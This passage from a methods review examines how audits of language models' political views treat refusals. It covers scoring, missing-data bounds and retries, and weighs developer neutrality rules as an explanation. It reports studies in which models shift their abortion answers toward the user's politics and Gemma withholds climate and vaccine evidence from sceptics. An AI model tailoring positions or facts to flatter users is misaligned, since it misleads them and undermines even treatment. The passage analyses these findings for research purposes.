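| Report as an outcome | 20% agree, 10% disagree, 70% no answer | None about the missing positions |

The 67% figure is correct for the 30 answers but misleading if readers take it as the model's usual response, because a user who sent this prompt would get support for the limit only one time in five.

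Midpoint scoring makes a model look more moderate and also steadier. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.47 among the 30 answers and 0.27 once the 70 midpoint values are included. Barmettler used this treatment for the Swiss Smartvote questionnaire, which scores its four answers as 0, 25, 75 and 100. Unreadable answers and refusals received a 50, a value that no politician could choose. The agreement score was

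agreement = 100 × (1 − mean squared difference / 100²)

A 50 therefore scores 75 points against a firm yes or no and about 94 against a "rather yes" or "rather no". A model that answered nothing would score at least 75% agreement with every member of parliament. Barmettler reduced this effect by excluding four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. The models' distance from the centre of parliament remained significant whatever value replaced the missing answers.

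The German audit's mismatch rule would give the same silent model 0% agreement with every party. The rule doesn't change the order of the parties for a single model, but it makes a model that refuses more often appear further from every party.

Some researchers replace each non-answer with an answer. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes refusals from its main analysis but also tests replacing them with the item's most common answer. In the speed-limit example, this would raise agreement to 90%. Choosing the replacements at random would give 55% on average, the same as midpoint scoring, but with added noise.

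Dropping non-answers also changes which questions a comparison covers. If one model refuses the items on migration and another refuses those on abortion, their remaining scores are based on different sets of questions. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias in international conflicts, recalculates its bias index without refusals and notes that the new figures are meant for comparing each model with itself rather than with the other models.

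### Missing at random and selective non-response

Dropping non-answers gives the right estimate of the missing positions only if the data are missing at random. Manski (2026) defines this in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* as statistical independence between whether an answer is missing and what it would have been. For the speed-limit item, a run that would have produced "agree" must be as likely to end in a non-answer as one that would have produced "disagree".

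Non-response is selective when the chance of a missing answer depends on what the answer would have been. Suppose 25 of the 100 runs would have ended in "agree" and 75 in "disagree", but the model gives no answer in 5 of the first group and 65 of the second. The researcher again sees 20 agree, 10 disagree and 70 non-answers. Dropping the non-answers gives 67% agreement, when the true figure is 25%.

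The counts are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which one applies. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, therefore calls missing at random a non-refutable assumption. Manski considers it rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments, in which everyone follows the assigned treatment and nobody drops out. A weaker assumption may be easier to defend, such as that answers are missing at random among items on the same topic, even if some topics have many more non-answers than others.

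Whether a model answers can also depend on who the prompt is about. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 refused any of them. On social questions, such as how it would feel about renting a room to the person, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans.

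A standard audit would have filtered out all these refusals before measuring bias, but including them did not reveal the unequal treatment. One word-list measure scored nearly all refusals as free of bias, so including them reduced the ratio between its scores for the two nationalities from 2.16 to 1.95. The group that the model refused more often appeared to be treated better. Kashif and colleagues conclude that scoring one reply at a time cannot detect a difference in refusal rates, so an audit has to compare the rates directly.

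### Worst-case bounds

Researchers who do not want to guess the missing answers can calculate the lowest and highest results that any set of missing answers would allow. If all 70 missing answers were "disagree", agreement would be 20%. If all were "agree", it would be 90%. With *a* as the average of the observed answers and *m* as the missing share, the bounds on a scale from 0 to 1 are

lowest = *a* × (1 − *m*)

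highest = *a* × (1 − *m*) + *m*

On a two-point scale, the distance between the bounds on the average equals the share of non-answers. For answers numbered from 1 to *M*, the distance is (*M* − 1) times that share, according to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026). On a four-point scale with 70% non-answers, the average could lie anywhere in a range of 2.1 points out of a possible 3.

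A thousand runs with the same proportions would still give bounds of 20% and 90%, because the uncertainty comes from the missing answers, not the sample size. Manski recounts that William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similar approach for surveys in 1954, and that Cochran later judged the results too wide to be useful. Manski replies that researchers should accept a wide range as the limit of what their data show, then state which further assumptions would narrow it.

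Knowing why answers are missing can narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) narrows them for a study of HIV in Malawi, where some results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away. If these reasons have nothing to do with HIV status, only the other missing results need worst-case assumptions.

Suppose the 70 non-answers consist of 30 no-position answers, 20 refusals and 20 invalid outputs caused by a server fault. If the fault affected runs at random, the researcher can exclude those 20 and calculate bounds of 25% (20 of 80) and 87.5% (70 of 80) for the rest. Excluding them would be wrong if a length limit had cut the outputs off, because long replies are more likely to exceed the limit and their positions may differ from those of short ones.

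### Lee bounds for comparing two groups

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds often include zero, which limits their practical use. Suppose the researcher repeats the speed-limit item with a sentence that identifies the user as an environmentalist. The model now agrees in 36 runs, disagrees in 4 and gives no answer in 60. Agreement among the answers rises from 67% to 90%, a difference of 23 percentage points. The worst-case bounds for this difference run from −54 to +76 points, so they don't show even its direction.

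Lee bounds, named after a 2009 paper by the economist David Lee, are narrower because they add the assumption that the change in the prompt can turn a non-answer into an answer but never the reverse. Every run answered without the extra sentence would then also have been answered with it. Of the 40 answers to the second prompt, 30 would come from runs that the model would have answered with either prompt and 10 from runs that it answered only because of the extra sentence, but the researcher does not know which are which.

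The researcher therefore removes ten answers in the two most extreme ways. Removing ten that agree leaves 26 of 30 agreeing, or 87%. Removing the four that disagree and six that agree leaves 30 of 30, or 100%. The original figure was 67%, so the effect on the runs that would be answered either way is between 20 and 33 points. This range does not include sampling error, which needs a separate calculation.

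In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) applied both kinds of bounds to conversations in which scripted users revealed their views on abortion before asking whether it should be legal. The table compares the average position in answers to strongly liberal and strongly conservative users, on a scale from 0 to 10. A positive difference means the answers moved towards the user's side.

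| System | Liberal users answered | Conservative users answered | Worst-case bounds | Lee bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 1.5 to 4.9 | 3.5 to 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26% | 16% | −6.3 to 9.5 | 7.8 to 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 35% | −8.0 to 8.1 | −0.4 to 4.6 |

For DeepSeek, the worst-case bounds allow a large difference in either direction, but the Lee bounds show a clear movement towards the user. For Claude, even the Lee bounds include zero. The evidence that Claude answered the two groups at different rates is much stronger than the evidence that it gave them different answers.

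The extra assumption is harder to interpret for models than for people. Lee's method concerns individuals who would respond under either condition. Timoneda's 50 conversations per identity all followed the same script, so the "individuals" differ only in the random variation of the model's replies. It is hard to say what it means for a particular conversation with a liberal user to be one in which the model would also have answered a conservative user.

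### Why people leave questions unanswered

Survey researchers usually separate neutral answers from missing ones. *SCBO* (2026), which prepares data from four large social surveys, removes skipped and refused answers but keeps neutral ones.

The distinction between a middle answer, a "don't know" and a refusal matters because people give them for different reasons. Someone who chooses the middle option may hold a moderate view or be torn between two strong considerations, although some choose it to avoid admitting they have no opinion. "Don't know" can mean that the respondent lacks information, finds the question unclear or does not want to make the effort of thinking about it. An open refusal more often suggests that the person has an answer but considers it private or embarrassing.

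A missing answer may have nothing to do with the respondent's views. In a survey used in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), only 36% of people gave a valid answer to three of the questions, because the survey asked those questions only of respondents who had opened their windows.

People answer most political questions in interviews. Wightman and colleagues examined 47 questions about values in the European Social Survey, and the median respondent answered all of them. The highest non-response rates were 14.9%, for the question on the respondent's own left-right position, and 13.2%, for the question on how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. At least one of the ten models in the study never answered these two questions, so the main analysis excluded both.

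Despite this overlap, a model's refusal differs from a person's reluctance to discuss a sensitive subject. A person who refuses to name a preferred party usually has one, but a model may have no settled position, and the side it takes when pressed to answer can depend on the wording of the instruction, as Röttger and colleagues found. Bounds for a model therefore describe the answers that some other prompt might have produced, not the possible values of a hidden opinion.

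A thousand refusals by one model, unlike those of a thousand people who each decide separately, may all result from one sentence in a system prompt, and may disappear when the provider deletes that sentence. Statistical methods that treat each refusal as independent evidence will then overstate what the researcher knows.

Finally, a researcher can repeat a question to a model that has no memory of the first attempt. A person asked the same question ten times would get irritated or change their answer, but with models, repeated asking became a normal way to fill gaps in the data.

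### Retrying until an answer comes

If each attempt at the speed-limit item fails independently with probability 70%, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. A researcher who retries up to ten times, keeps the first valid answer and publishes only the final data would report about 3% non-answers.

| Non-answer rate per attempt | Still unanswered after ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
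| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The retries make the data set look complete but add almost no information about the missing positions. The answers still divide two to one, as the original 30 did, so the result depends on the same assumption as dropping the non-answers.

The number of non-answers a retry rule hides depends on how they are distributed across items. If a model always answers 30% of the items and never answers the other 70%, retrying leaves its non-answer rate at 70%. Retrying also changes little when the model returns the same refusal every time, as it mostly will at temperature 0.

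#### Rozado's audit of 24 models

The best-known use of retries is in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024). Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model took each test ten times, for a total of 2,640 completed tests. Rozado asked every question in a fresh chat and added text before and after it to encourage the model to choose one of the permitted answers.

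Rozado used another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, to match each reply to an answer option or mark it as invalid. When a reply was invalid, he repeated the test item up to ten times. If he still got no valid answer, he left the item blank, except in three tests that did not accept blanks, where he chose an answer at random.

Random answers were needed for 105 of 96,240 questions, or about 0.1%. This rate understates how often questions went unanswered. The 96,240 questions come from all 11 tests, but random answers were possible in only three of them, and the 105 cases exclude every item left blank in the other eight.

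Rozado also reported that the share of invalid replies, counting retries, averaged 11% across the conversational models. It was below 1% for some, including a version of Gemini, but 31% for Claude Instant and 33% for GPT-4, mostly because these models said they had no political preferences. If every GPT-4 item had failed 33% of the time, ten attempts would have left fewer than 2 items in 100,000 unanswered. GPT-4's place on the political charts therefore does not show that a third of its replies took no usable position.

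In a replication, Rozado removed the text after each question, lowered the temperature and allowed longer replies. The average rate of invalid answers rose to 20%, but the political results barely changed. This is reassuring about the scores. However, both the original test and the replication used only valid answers, so the replication could not show what position, if any, the missing replies would have supported.

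#### What later audits changed

Later researchers have kept retries but are more likely to publish first-attempt results. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adapt their political answers to information about the user, and reported first-attempt refusal rates separately. When the prompt included a description of the user, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the time on the first attempt, while most of the open models refused less than 1%.

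Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of these prompts even after retries, and non-answers were more frequent when the description suggested a conservative user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues excluded Gemini from this part of the analysis. For the other models, they checked that the effect of the user's ideology remained when they compared only the cases that had answers for users of every ideology. Without this check, a difference in which questions a model answered could be mistaken for a difference in political position.

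Excluding a model that rarely answers is reasonable when the aim is to measure positions, but it changes which models the conclusions apply to. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* warns that the models left in its analysis may be those most willing to give confident forecasts.

Other studies set their rules for non-answers in advance. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* used a preregistered plan, did not fill in missing answers and required at least 10% valid simulated responses for each question. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing the treatment that gives the most attractive result. The 10% threshold is low, though, because at that level the worst-case bounds for a yes-or-no question would be 90 percentage points wide.

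Timoneda goes furthest in treating refusal as a result in its own right, and counts answers that take no position as refusals. Timoneda reports the effect of the user's identity both with refusals excluded and with refusals scored as 5.

### What to disclose

A non-answer rate needs a stated denominator. In the earlier example, with 30 no-position answers, 20 refusals and 20 invalid outputs, the refusal rate is 20% of all runs but 25% of the readable replies. Counting no-position answers as refusals raises these figures to 50% and 62.5%. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* gives a formula whose denominator is the sum of compliant replies, partial refusals and full refusals.

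Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate before any filtering, separately for each group the audit compares. The method of detecting refusals belongs in the report too. In their second set of prompts, a search for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals that used a curly one, all in replies about North Koreans. As a result, the measured refusal rate for North Koreans was 1.15 times the rate for the other nationality, instead of 1.76 times.

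A study that retries non-answers should state which outputs triggered another attempt, whether the prompt or settings changed, how many attempts were allowed and what happened when all of them failed. It should also give the non-answer rate for the first attempt and the share of items still unanswered at the end. A rate calculated over all attempts, like Rozado's, gives more weight to items that often draw non-answers, because they generate more replies.

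Studies should also report the non-answer rate for each item. An average rate of 10% on a 50-item questionnaire could mean that a model never answered five of the items, or that it failed to answer each item one time in ten. In the first case, the researcher can look for what the five items have in common, such as a topic or a word. In the second, the cause is more likely to be something that affects the whole test, such as the instructions or the software that reads the answers.

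## Explanation one: developers' rules on political neutrality

When a model won't say whether abortion should be legal, an obvious explanation is that its developer didn't want it to. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. The developer has a rule about political questions.
2. The rule reaches the model through post-training, a system prompt or a filter.
3. Non-answers occur where the rule applies, and not elsewhere.

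Models can decline political questions for reasons other than their developers' neutrality rules, and some developers' rules discourage refusal. Refusals alone therefore don't show that such rules are the cause, and the argument depends on what the rules are.

### What developers have published

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In the December 2025 version, the headings in the political section include "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits", according to Timoneda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the reasoning that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the aim as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources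 without imposing an editorial stance".

Most of these rules are defaults. OpenAI says that users and the companies that build products on its models can override most of its guidelines. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the objective point of view among the user-level rules.

OpenAI has also tested its models against this standard. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) commits the company to keeping ChatGPT objective by default. The test used about 500 prompts, each in five versions with different political slants. MediaPost reports that bias mostly took the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or language that amplified the user's slant. OpenAI also scored political refusals as a fault, but found few of them. By this standard, a model fails if it presents a political view as its own or refuses to discuss the subject.

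Anthropic's rules give Claude more room to withhold its opinion. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks it to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on them. If a user asks directly, Claude may politely decline to share its view. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, and Anthropic's example is the ethics of abortion. The company's even-handedness test from November 2025 instead measures whether Claude gives equal help with matched requests from opposing sides.

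The other developers' public statements are less specific. Timoneda recounts that xAI's leadership presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considered too "woke" and promised in 2023 to make it more neutral. That aim concerns the direction of Grok's answers and doesn't specify which questions Grok should answer. Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot answered, which limits the subject rather than the opinions expressed.

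The US government has also given developers a commercial reason to avoid partisan answers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 on how agencies should write these requirements into contracts. But a balanced answer would satisfy the order as well as a refusal would. OpenAI published its rules on objectivity in February 2025, before the order was signed, so the order cannot be their origin.

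### Rules that produce different non-answers

"Neutrality" can refer to at least three rules, which lead to different behaviour.

| Rule | "Should abortion be legal?" | "Write an essay in favour of legal abortion" |
|---|---|---|
| Give no opinions | A disclaimer, or arguments for both sides | Writes the essay |
| Answer evenly | A fair account of both sides, with or without a conclusion | Writes the essay, and would write the opposite one equally well |
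| Avoid the topic | Refuses | Refuses |

A political questionnaire contains only questions of the kind in the middle column. A researcher who sees a no-position answer cannot tell whether the developer wanted the model to withhold its opinion or to represent both sides. Requests for one-sided texts help identify a rule to avoid the topic, because only that rule predicts a refusal.

The rule against expressing opinions can also conflict with the rule to answer evenly. A model that replies to every political request with "people disagree about this" expresses no opinion, but it doesn't answer evenly in any useful sense. Claude, the judge in Anthropic's test, did not count such replies as even-handed.

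Anthropic says in its post on even-handedness that it applies its rules to Claude both through instructions in the system prompt and through post-training, which rewards replies that match a list of desired traits. Instructions alone can have a large effect. The political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that a small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A model's neutral behaviour may therefore come from its training or only from its instructions.

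### Writing tasks in Swedish

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Chalmers University of Technology, tested six models on requests for political texts. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish voting advice applications, added ten of their own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece, a press release or a social media post. Each combination had three versions, which asked for a text about the proposal, a text on why it was a good idea, or a text on why it was a bad idea. This produced 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total.

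Bruinsma and colleagues collected the texts between 30 July and 12 August 2026, a few weeks before the Swedish election. They sent each prompt once, at temperature 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text as for, against, neutral or a refusal.

| Model | Refusals | Blank outputs | Proposals with mostly neutral texts (of 107) | Argued in favour when asked | Argued against when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
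| GPT Chat Latest | 0.2% | 0 | 77 | 83.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.6% | 228 | 43 | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9% | 0 | 31 | 90.6% | 98.9% |
| Mistral Large | 0.1% | 0 | 22 | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.9% | 1,720 | 11 | 82.9% | 97.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.7% | 4 | 9 | 93.2% | 97.0% |

The fourth column covers only the version that did not specify a side. A proposal counts there if at least half of the model's texts about it were neutral or balanced.

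These results are hard to reconcile with a rule to avoid political topics. The proposals included imprisoning children, banning burqas in public and leaving NATO, yet no model refused most of the neutral prompts on any of them. However, Bruinsma and colleagues sent the prompts through a programming interface, so a filter or system prompt in the consumer apps could have blocked some of these topics. They also did not ask the models which party to vote for, the question that election restrictions are most likely to cover.

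GPT behaved as one would expect from OpenAI's published rules. It almost never refused, usually wrote balanced texts when the user had not chosen a side, and took a side when the user asked for one. The balance is more striking because the "neutral" prompts were not entirely neutral. The paper's example is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites a text in favour. Grok and DeepSeek may have written some of their supportive texts because of such wording.

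The models complied more often with requests to argue against a proposal than for it. This may be because criticising a policy is easier than defending it without caveats. The list contains proposals from both left and right, so the difference isn't evidence that the models treat the two sides unevenly.

The models produced 1,952 blank outputs and 1,301 refusals. Nearly all of the blanks came from DeepSeek, and all but one of DeepSeek's occurred because the output reached its length limit. If Bruinsma and colleagues had counted blanks as refusals, DeepSeek's refusal rate would have risen from 2.9% to almost 10%, and a reader might have blamed a political rule for what looks like a technical fault. Two people were due to check the judge's labels on a sample of 540 texts but had not finished when the paper appeared, so nobody yet knows how accurately the judge recognised refusals in Swedish.

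In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), study co-author Moa Johansson comments that most of the companies "seem to strive for fairly neutral and inoffensive texts". That is a reasonable guess about OpenAI, which has published such an aim, but for the other companies she infers the aim from their chatbots' behaviour. The paper itself is more cautious, listing safety policies, system instructions, training data composition and post-training decisions as possible causes of such patterns.

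### Six systems and users who reveal their politics

Timoneda examined the other kind of request, in which the user asks for the model's own view. The study consists of 7,500 conversations with six models. Three are commercial models accessed through their developers' interfaces (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3), and three have public weights and ran on local computers (Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash).

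In most conversations, a scripted user first sent seven messages that revealed a randomly assigned identity. The five identities for abortion ranged from strongly conservative through undecided to strongly liberal. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer, whatever the model had replied. In a comparison group, the user revealed nothing and began with the question. Other conversations dealt with Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza, a topic with nothing at stake. Each combination of system, topic and identity had 50 conversations.

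Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sorted every answer into one of three classes:

- The model *takes a position* if it presents a view as its own. This includes an endorsed balance, such as "I think both sides have real merit".
- It *refuses* if it gives no view of its own. A list of arguments that the model attributes to others counts as a refusal.
- It *asserts a default* if it states one side as plain fact, as models usually do on climate change.

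A text that Bruinsma and colleagues would label neutral could therefore easily count as a refusal for Timoneda.

The judges agreed on the class of 93.9% of the answers, and Timoneda excluded the rest. The evidence that the judges match human coding is weaker. Timoneda alone had scored 700 answers about abortion from an earlier GPT release, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The judges' scores correlated with Timoneda's at 0.74 on the 145 answers that both judges scored. The judges set aside the other 555, nearly all as refusals. Timoneda had given 208 of those 555 a 6 or a 7, and so saw a slight lean towards legal abortion in more than a third of the answers that the judges treated as having no position. No human coder checked answers from the other five systems or on the other topics.

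| System | Refused on abortion, user revealed nothing | Refused on abortion, all answers | Refused on Catalan independence, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 35% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 75% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first column of figures covers only the opening question, before the user pressed for an answer.

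Gemma refused all 900 times that users asked it about abortion. It ran locally, without any filters or hidden instructions from Google's products, so the refusals must come from the model's training. The same applies to Mistral and DeepSeek. This only partly supports the second step of the argument, because training can produce refusals even if nobody wrote a rule requiring them.

#### What the refusals hide

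Many models that usually refused still changed their position to suit the user when they did answer. Timoneda measured this as a slope, the average change in an answer each time the user's identity became one step more liberal.

| System | Slope, positions only | Slope, refusals scored as 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
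| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The two extreme identities are four steps apart, so DeepSeek's slope of 1.53 corresponds to a shift of about six points on the ten-point scale. When DeepSeek gave strongly conservative users a position, it said on average that abortion should be illegal in practically all cases (0.09). Scoring refusals as 5 makes three-quarters of DeepSeek's answers identical and lowers the slope to 0.36. The bounds in the previous section confirm that the shift among DeepSeek's answers is real.

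On climate change, scoring refusals as 5 raises Gemma's slope from 0.20 to 0.69 instead of hiding it. When Gemma answered, it nearly always attributed serious warming to humans, but it declined to answer climate sceptics almost half the time.

### Does pineapple on pizza prove that restraint is a choice?

All six systems gave opinions on pineapple pizza and adjusted them to the user's taste. Claude's answers averaged 4.5 out of 10 for users who disliked it and 8.2 for users who loved it. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is "a policy, not a missing capacity", and adds that the developer decides which topics the policy covers.

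The pizza conversations show that the models can express a preference, but not that a developer chose to stop them from doing so on abortion. If the people who rated replies during post-training liked playful answers about food and careful ones about abortion, the model could learn the difference without any written rule. Timoneda's definition of a system's "policy" includes behaviour that emerges in training, and the paper's conclusion states that the study identifies "deployed behavior rather than intent".

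The comparison is also weaker than it first appears. It is fairest when the user has revealed nothing about themselves, because the conversations then differ only in the question.

| System | Refused on abortion | Refused on pizza |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 97% |

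Only Claude and Grok answered the question about pizza but refused the one about abortion. GPT answered both. Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemma declined both, which fits a general tendency to reply that an AI has no tastes or opinions. A model with that tendency will give non-answers on a political questionnaire even if its developer never thought about politics.

The pizza figures for those three systems are unreliable, though, because the judges often disagreed about whether a light-hearted reply expressed a view, and the percentages leave out the disputed replies. The published rates imply that the judges agreed on only about 10 of DeepSeek's 50 replies and 31 of Gemma's. By the GPT-5.5 judge's labels alone, DeepSeek declined 18% of the time and Gemma 60%. Timoneda bases no claim on these figures, and they are also too weak to prove a general habit.

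Such a habit could not be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's refusals clearly depend on the subject, whether or not anyone at the company decided that they should. After the user had chatted about pizza, DeepSeek declined to answer in only 1 of the 444 pizza responses on which the judges agreed. After an equally long chat about abortion, it still declined about three-quarters of the time.

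### Claude Opus 4 and the effect of adding arguments

Tests of an older Claude model show in more detail where refusals begin and end. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models about contested American issues from a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. They asked five of the models, including Claude Opus 4, about all 107 issues. Each prompt described two positions and demanded a choice between A and B, with wording such as "No neutral responses allowed". They ran each of six versions of the prompt 15 times, which gave 90 answers per issue.

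Most models complied, failing to choose only 0.2% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4 failed to choose in more than 30% of its answers on 19 issues.

| Issue | Claude Opus 4 did not choose |
|---|---|
| Gun control | 83.3% |
| American socialism | 76.7% |
| Reparations for slavery | 74.4% |
| Sanctuary cities | 68.9% |
| Legal abortion | 37.8% |

Triedman and Shmatikov then added arguments from the website to the prompt. The refusals almost disappeared, even when the prompt contained the same number of arguments for each side. The researchers suspect that Anthropic intentionally trained the model not to reveal political views.

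The concentration of refusals on political subjects supports this explanation, since a general tendency to refuse multiple-choice questions would have affected golf and school uniforms as well. The effect of the added arguments is harder to explain. The prompt still asked which position the model supported, so a firm rule against giving political opinions should still have applied. Perhaps the model treated the longer prompt as a request to judge the texts provided, which the rule did not cover. Or it may have learned to refuse short, bare questions that resemble a political test, without learning the principle behind the refusals.

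The percentages include unreadable outputs as well as refusals, because a program searched each output for an A or a B and recorded everything else as "Other". Triedman and Shmatikov published their results the year before Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, so the constitution cannot be the source of this behaviour, and any rule responsible must have been an earlier one.

The refusals also distort the paper's comparison between models. Gun control is among the issues in the paper on which models disagreed most, because Claude 3.5 Haiku supported it in 98.9% of its answers and Claude Opus 4 in only 14.4%. But Opus 4 made a choice in only 15 of its 90 answers, and in 13 of those it supported gun control, as Haiku did. Triedman and Shmatikov left out the issues with the most refusals when they selected ten of these disagreements for further tests.

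### A rule, a failed rule or a side effect

The explanation based on rules fits Claude best. Anthropic has published a rule allowing Claude to withhold its opinion on contested questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused every time when an unknown user asked whether abortion should be legal, but hardly ever when asked about pizza. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused fewer than one in a hundred Swedish writing tasks, including one-sided ones. A rule against giving opinions predicts these results, although they come from different Claude models.

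The same rule does not predict which users Claude would take a position with. Claude took a position in 48 of 139 answers (35%) to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of answers to everyone else. No published rule requires that difference, and it violates Anthropic's commitment to treat both sides evenly. Timoneda points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

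The wording of the script may explain the difference. The strongly conservative user's last substantive message was that abortion should be "completely illegal, no exceptions". All 50 of Claude's replies to it argued for exceptions, for instance after rape or in an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman. Claude had therefore taken a position before the user asked for one, and may have continued from there. The strongly liberal user wanted abortion to be "legal, full stop", a demand that raises no comparable medical emergency. If this is right, the difference comes from concern about medical harm overriding the rule on opinions, not from a preference for conservative users. A script in which both users made equally extreme demands could test this.

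GPT-5.5 departs from its developer's rules in a different way. OpenAI counts personal political opinions as a form of bias, and GPT wrote mostly balanced texts in the Swedish study. Yet in Timoneda's conversations it took a position in 98% of its first answers to unknown users, with an average of 6.79, on the side of legal abortion. The user insisted on a direct answer only after the first reply, so that pressure cannot explain the result. Part of the difference between the two studies could be due to the language, the model version or the judges' rule that endorsing a balance counts as taking a position. Still, a researcher who tried to infer OpenAI's rules from these conversations alone would probably have got them wrong.

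Other refusals stopped when the user insisted. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek answered 19% of the initial questions, 95% after the user pressed once, and 97% after the user pressed again. Mistral went from 1% to 13% and then 61%. This pattern is consistent with a default that users may override, or with a weak habit that competes with the model's training to follow instructions. A filter that blocked the topic would not normally produce it. Gemma kept refusing throughout on both abortion and independence.

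But even Gemma was not neutral throughout. While strongly liberal users were explaining their views on abortion, its replies leaned towards their side, with average scores of 6.0, 6.5 and 7.0 after the first three statements. When the users then asked for its opinion, Gemma refused. This suggests that the model had learned to decline a certain type of question rather than to keep its political views out of the conversation, although Timoneda did not plan this analysis in advance.

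Gemma's refusals on climate change look even less like the result of a neutrality rule. It answered at least 96% of the questions from users who were undecided or accepted the science, but only a little over half of those from sceptics. In a later test about vaccine safety, it refused to answer strong sceptics 47% of the time and anyone else at most 5% of the time. A developer who wanted neutrality on these subjects would hardly want the model to state the evidence only to people who already accept it. The refusals are more plausibly a side effect of training. If raters preferred replies that avoided contradicting the user, a model could learn to refuse when the facts and the user disagree.

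Comparing two versions of a product does not settle the question either. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and compared the results with those for Grok 4.3 in July. The share of answers that took a position rose from 13% to 33% for moderately conservative users and from 1% to 16% for strongly conservative ones. Answers to strongly liberal users went from an average of 9.2, which indicates strong support for legal abortion, to 4.4. The shift matches what xAI's leadership has said it wants, but it could also be an accident of new training data, and Timoneda found no way to tell from outside the company. No one can repeat the Grok 3 test, because xAI no longer offers that model.

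## Explanation two: restrictions required by governments

Some developers restrict political answers because a government holds them responsible for what their models write. The link between legal duty and refusal is unusually easy to trace in China, which has published both its law and a test of whether models refuse the questions they are meant to refuse.

### From China's law to a missing answer

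The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including through programming interfaces. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 9 makes providers legally responsible as producers of online content.

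Providers are under pressure to refuse questions because of the consequences of a forbidden answer, although no article requires their models to refuse. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment, and regulators can suspend a service in serious cases. Since nobody can check every reply in advance, declining a whole class of questions is an easy precaution.

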